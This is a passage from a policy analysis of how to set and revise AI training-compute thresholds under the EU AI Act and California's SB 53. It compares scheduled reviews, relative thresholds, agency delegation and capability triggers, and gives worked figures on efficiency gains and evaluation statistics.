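Even so, the workload is large. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). At that size, it would have about two covered models per staff member at the end of 2026 and more than four by the end of 2028, if the median forecasts are right.

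### What the threshold is supposed to catch

Erben and colleagues ask whether the aim is to learn what is coming next or to cover every model with a given capability. Most disputes about revising the number are disagreements about this aim. If the aim is to follow the frontier, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year. To keep covering models with the same capability, it has to fall as methods improve.

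If a regulator started with a threshold of 10^25 and adjusted it for two years to follow the frontier, it would rise to between 1.6 and 2.5 × 10^26. If the regulator adjusted it to follow a fixed capability instead, it would fall to 1.1 × 10^24 if training efficiency tripled each year, or to 2.8 × 10^23 if efficiency grew sixfold each year. The two policies would produce thresholds more than a hundredfold apart, so a regulator can't satisfy both by choosing a number in between.

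Erben and colleagues want the threshold to follow the frontier and pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend that the EU raise it from 10^25 to 10^26, because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Once a capability spreads to cheaper models, they would rely on other legal tools and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

The Act gives Erben and colleagues some support, since it says the thresholds should "reflect the state of the art". But their recommendation assumes that training compute is growing faster than efficiency, which is true if efficiency improves threefold a year but false if it improves sixfold. They list efficiency growing faster than compute as one of two developments that could defeat their approach and force the threshold down.

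The other is a shift towards improving existing base models with post-training that takes little compute, which they think would make compute thresholds useless. They saw no sign of this shift when they wrote. A few months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. One model doesn't establish a trend, but there is now more reason to worry about this.

### Four ways to revise a threshold

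| Method | Who decides | How fast | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with scheduled reviews | Legislature, or a regulator after consultation | Every six to twelve months, plus the time to change the rule | Methods improve suddenly between reviews |
| Fixed fraction of the largest run | Nobody, once the formula is law | As soon as the regulator learns of a larger run | It rises while dangerous models below it stay dangerous |
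| Power delegated to an agency | The agency, often subject to a veto | Weeks to months | The agency lacks staff, gives in to pressure or does nothing |
| Capability trigger | Whoever runs the tests | Once somebody tests a model | Tests come after training and can miss an ability |

#### Scheduled reviews

Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold every six months. Each review would have to allow for the largest training runs roughly doubling in size before the next one. Over the same period, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 2.4 if training efficiency improves sixfold a year.

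Companies need some warning before the threshold changes, because a large training run takes two to six months and could begin under one threshold and finish under another. Erben and colleagues would have the regulator publish the range it expects for the next threshold. But a company could time its runs to suit the schedule, and might hold back or release information shortly before a review to influence the result. A law could apply whichever threshold was in force when training began, but a company that expected a lower threshold would then have a reason to start early.

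#### A fraction of the largest run

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady. Kumar and Manning forecast that it would cover about 15 new models a year. In their version, the regulator would set the threshold every three months, based on the largest model at that time.

A threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run can jump, though. Until February 2025, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at an estimated 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 5.0 × 10^24. Then xAI released Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, which would have raised the threshold ninefold at the next update, to 4.6 × 10^25. A new model the size of GPT-4o would have been covered in January and exempt by summer, despite being no safer. Of the 25 models on the list with a numerical estimate, 19 are below the higher threshold.

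The regulator also has to know how large the largest training run is, and leading developers rarely publish that. A company could raise the threshold for its smaller models by exaggerating the size of its largest run. Training a larger model just to do this would be far too expensive, so the regulator could prevent most such exaggeration by accepting only figures it had checked. A secret run is harder to deal with, because leaving it out would make the threshold too low for everyone else.

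#### Delegation to an agency

Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent body that constantly monitors the technology and can act between reviews. Its staff would build up knowledge that a committee meeting twice a year would not. The drawback is uncertainty for companies, which could be covered at short notice. A minimum period between changes would help, with an exception for emergencies.

Such a body could also improve the evidence on efficiency gains. Nobody has measured them well at the scale of the largest models, because that would mean repeating very expensive training runs with and without each new method. Erben and colleagues ask whether regulators could pay for targeted experiments of this kind. Small experiments would be affordable, though a method that saves half the compute on a small model may save more or less on a large one.

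#### Capability triggers

A threshold based on what a model can do doesn't need adjusting for efficiency, although somebody has to keep the tests up to date. Since it has the weaknesses of any capability test, tests could be more useful for deciding where to put the compute threshold. Suppose a regulator tests strong models below the line and finds a dangerous ability in one of them. To cover similar models until the next revision, it would need a new line at or below:

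T = C ÷ g^t

Here C is the training compute of the dangerous model, g is the yearly efficiency gain, and t is the number of years until the next revision. If C is 4 × 10^25 and the next revision is a year away, the threshold should be about 1.3 × 10^25 at a gain of 3 times a year, 7 × 10^24 at 6 times, and 2.5 × 10^24 at 16 times. Halving the time between revisions would allow a higher threshold, which would exempt some harmless models. The formula works only if the regulator has found the dangerous model that takes the least compute to train, and it may not have.

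### The Commission's power and California's annual report

In the EU, the European Commission can itself change the number by adopting a delegated act, a secondary law that fills in details of the main one. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission could respond to a breakthrough within a year. Under the Act, the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds when necessary, but it decides when that is, and so far the main threshold is still 10^25.

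An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the legislature removed this power to address opponents' concerns. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the evidence every year and recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027.

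The department can only recommend a new threshold, and changing the law requires lawmakers to pass a bill and the governor to sign it. SB 53 was before the Assembly committee in September 2025 and took effect the following January, so a recommendation made in January 2027 might take effect at the start of 2028. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, a threshold meant to cover a fixed capability would by then be six times too high, even if it was right when the department recommended it.

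There was a reasonable case for removing the Attorney General's power. The Attorney General enforces SB 53, and an official who can both sue companies and decide which companies the law covers has a lot of discretion. The Commission has the same two roles, checked mainly by a possible veto. California could revise the threshold almost as quickly, with less discretion, by letting the Department of Technology move it within limits set by statute, say between 10^25 and 10^26, unless the legislature objects.

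### Sparing small firms without exempting dangerous models

The pressure to raise a threshold will be greatest when many smaller companies have begun to cross it. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today is capable enough to need careful testing. If training becomes 6 times more efficient each year, a startup could train an equally capable model with 10^25 FLOP in about 16 months. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 at that point would save the startup the cost of testing, even though its model would be as capable as the one that needed testing.

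More developers also mean more chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each developer of such a model has a 1% chance per year of releasing it without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 5% with five developers and about 39% with fifty.

The danger from a given capability can fall, however. If software companies have used earlier models to find and fix their security flaws, a later model with the same hacking ability will find fewer. Erben and colleagues treat such adaptation as a reason to raise thresholds. Adaptation will be faster for some risks than for others, since a company can send out a software patch in days, while a new vaccine takes months at best. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence of adaptation on each risk before it exempts a whole class of models.

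Erben and colleagues also suggest raising the threshold if evaluations keep finding little risk. This is a better reason than a shortage of staff, but showing that the risk is low takes many evaluations. If a regulator tests ten randomly chosen models and finds none dangerous, as many as a quarter of all similar models could still be dangerous, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to one in twenty, the regulator would need about 59 clean results.

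A shortage of staff is a good reason to reduce the work each model requires of its developer and examiner. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* mentions lighter duties for less risky models, along with a bigger regulator, as an alternative to covering fewer models. The EU could, for example, keep notification at 10^25 and require a full evaluation only above a higher threshold that rises with the compute used to train frontier models. Officials could still use the notices to identify models below that threshold that they should examine.

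Lowering a threshold has the drawback of also covering old models that don't benefit from the new methods. In 2023, 4 known models were above 10^25 and 19 were above 10^24, so a threshold ten times lower would have covered nearly five times as many. A legislature could avoid much of this problem by applying the lower threshold only to models trained after a certain date. Erben and colleagues worry that such date limits would complicate the law, but checking when a model was trained is easier than assessing what each outdated model can do.

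Raising the threshold is less risky in the EU than in California, because the Commission can still designate a dangerous model that falls below it. California's SB 53 has no equivalent power, so a model below a raised threshold would stay exempt until the legislature changed the law again.
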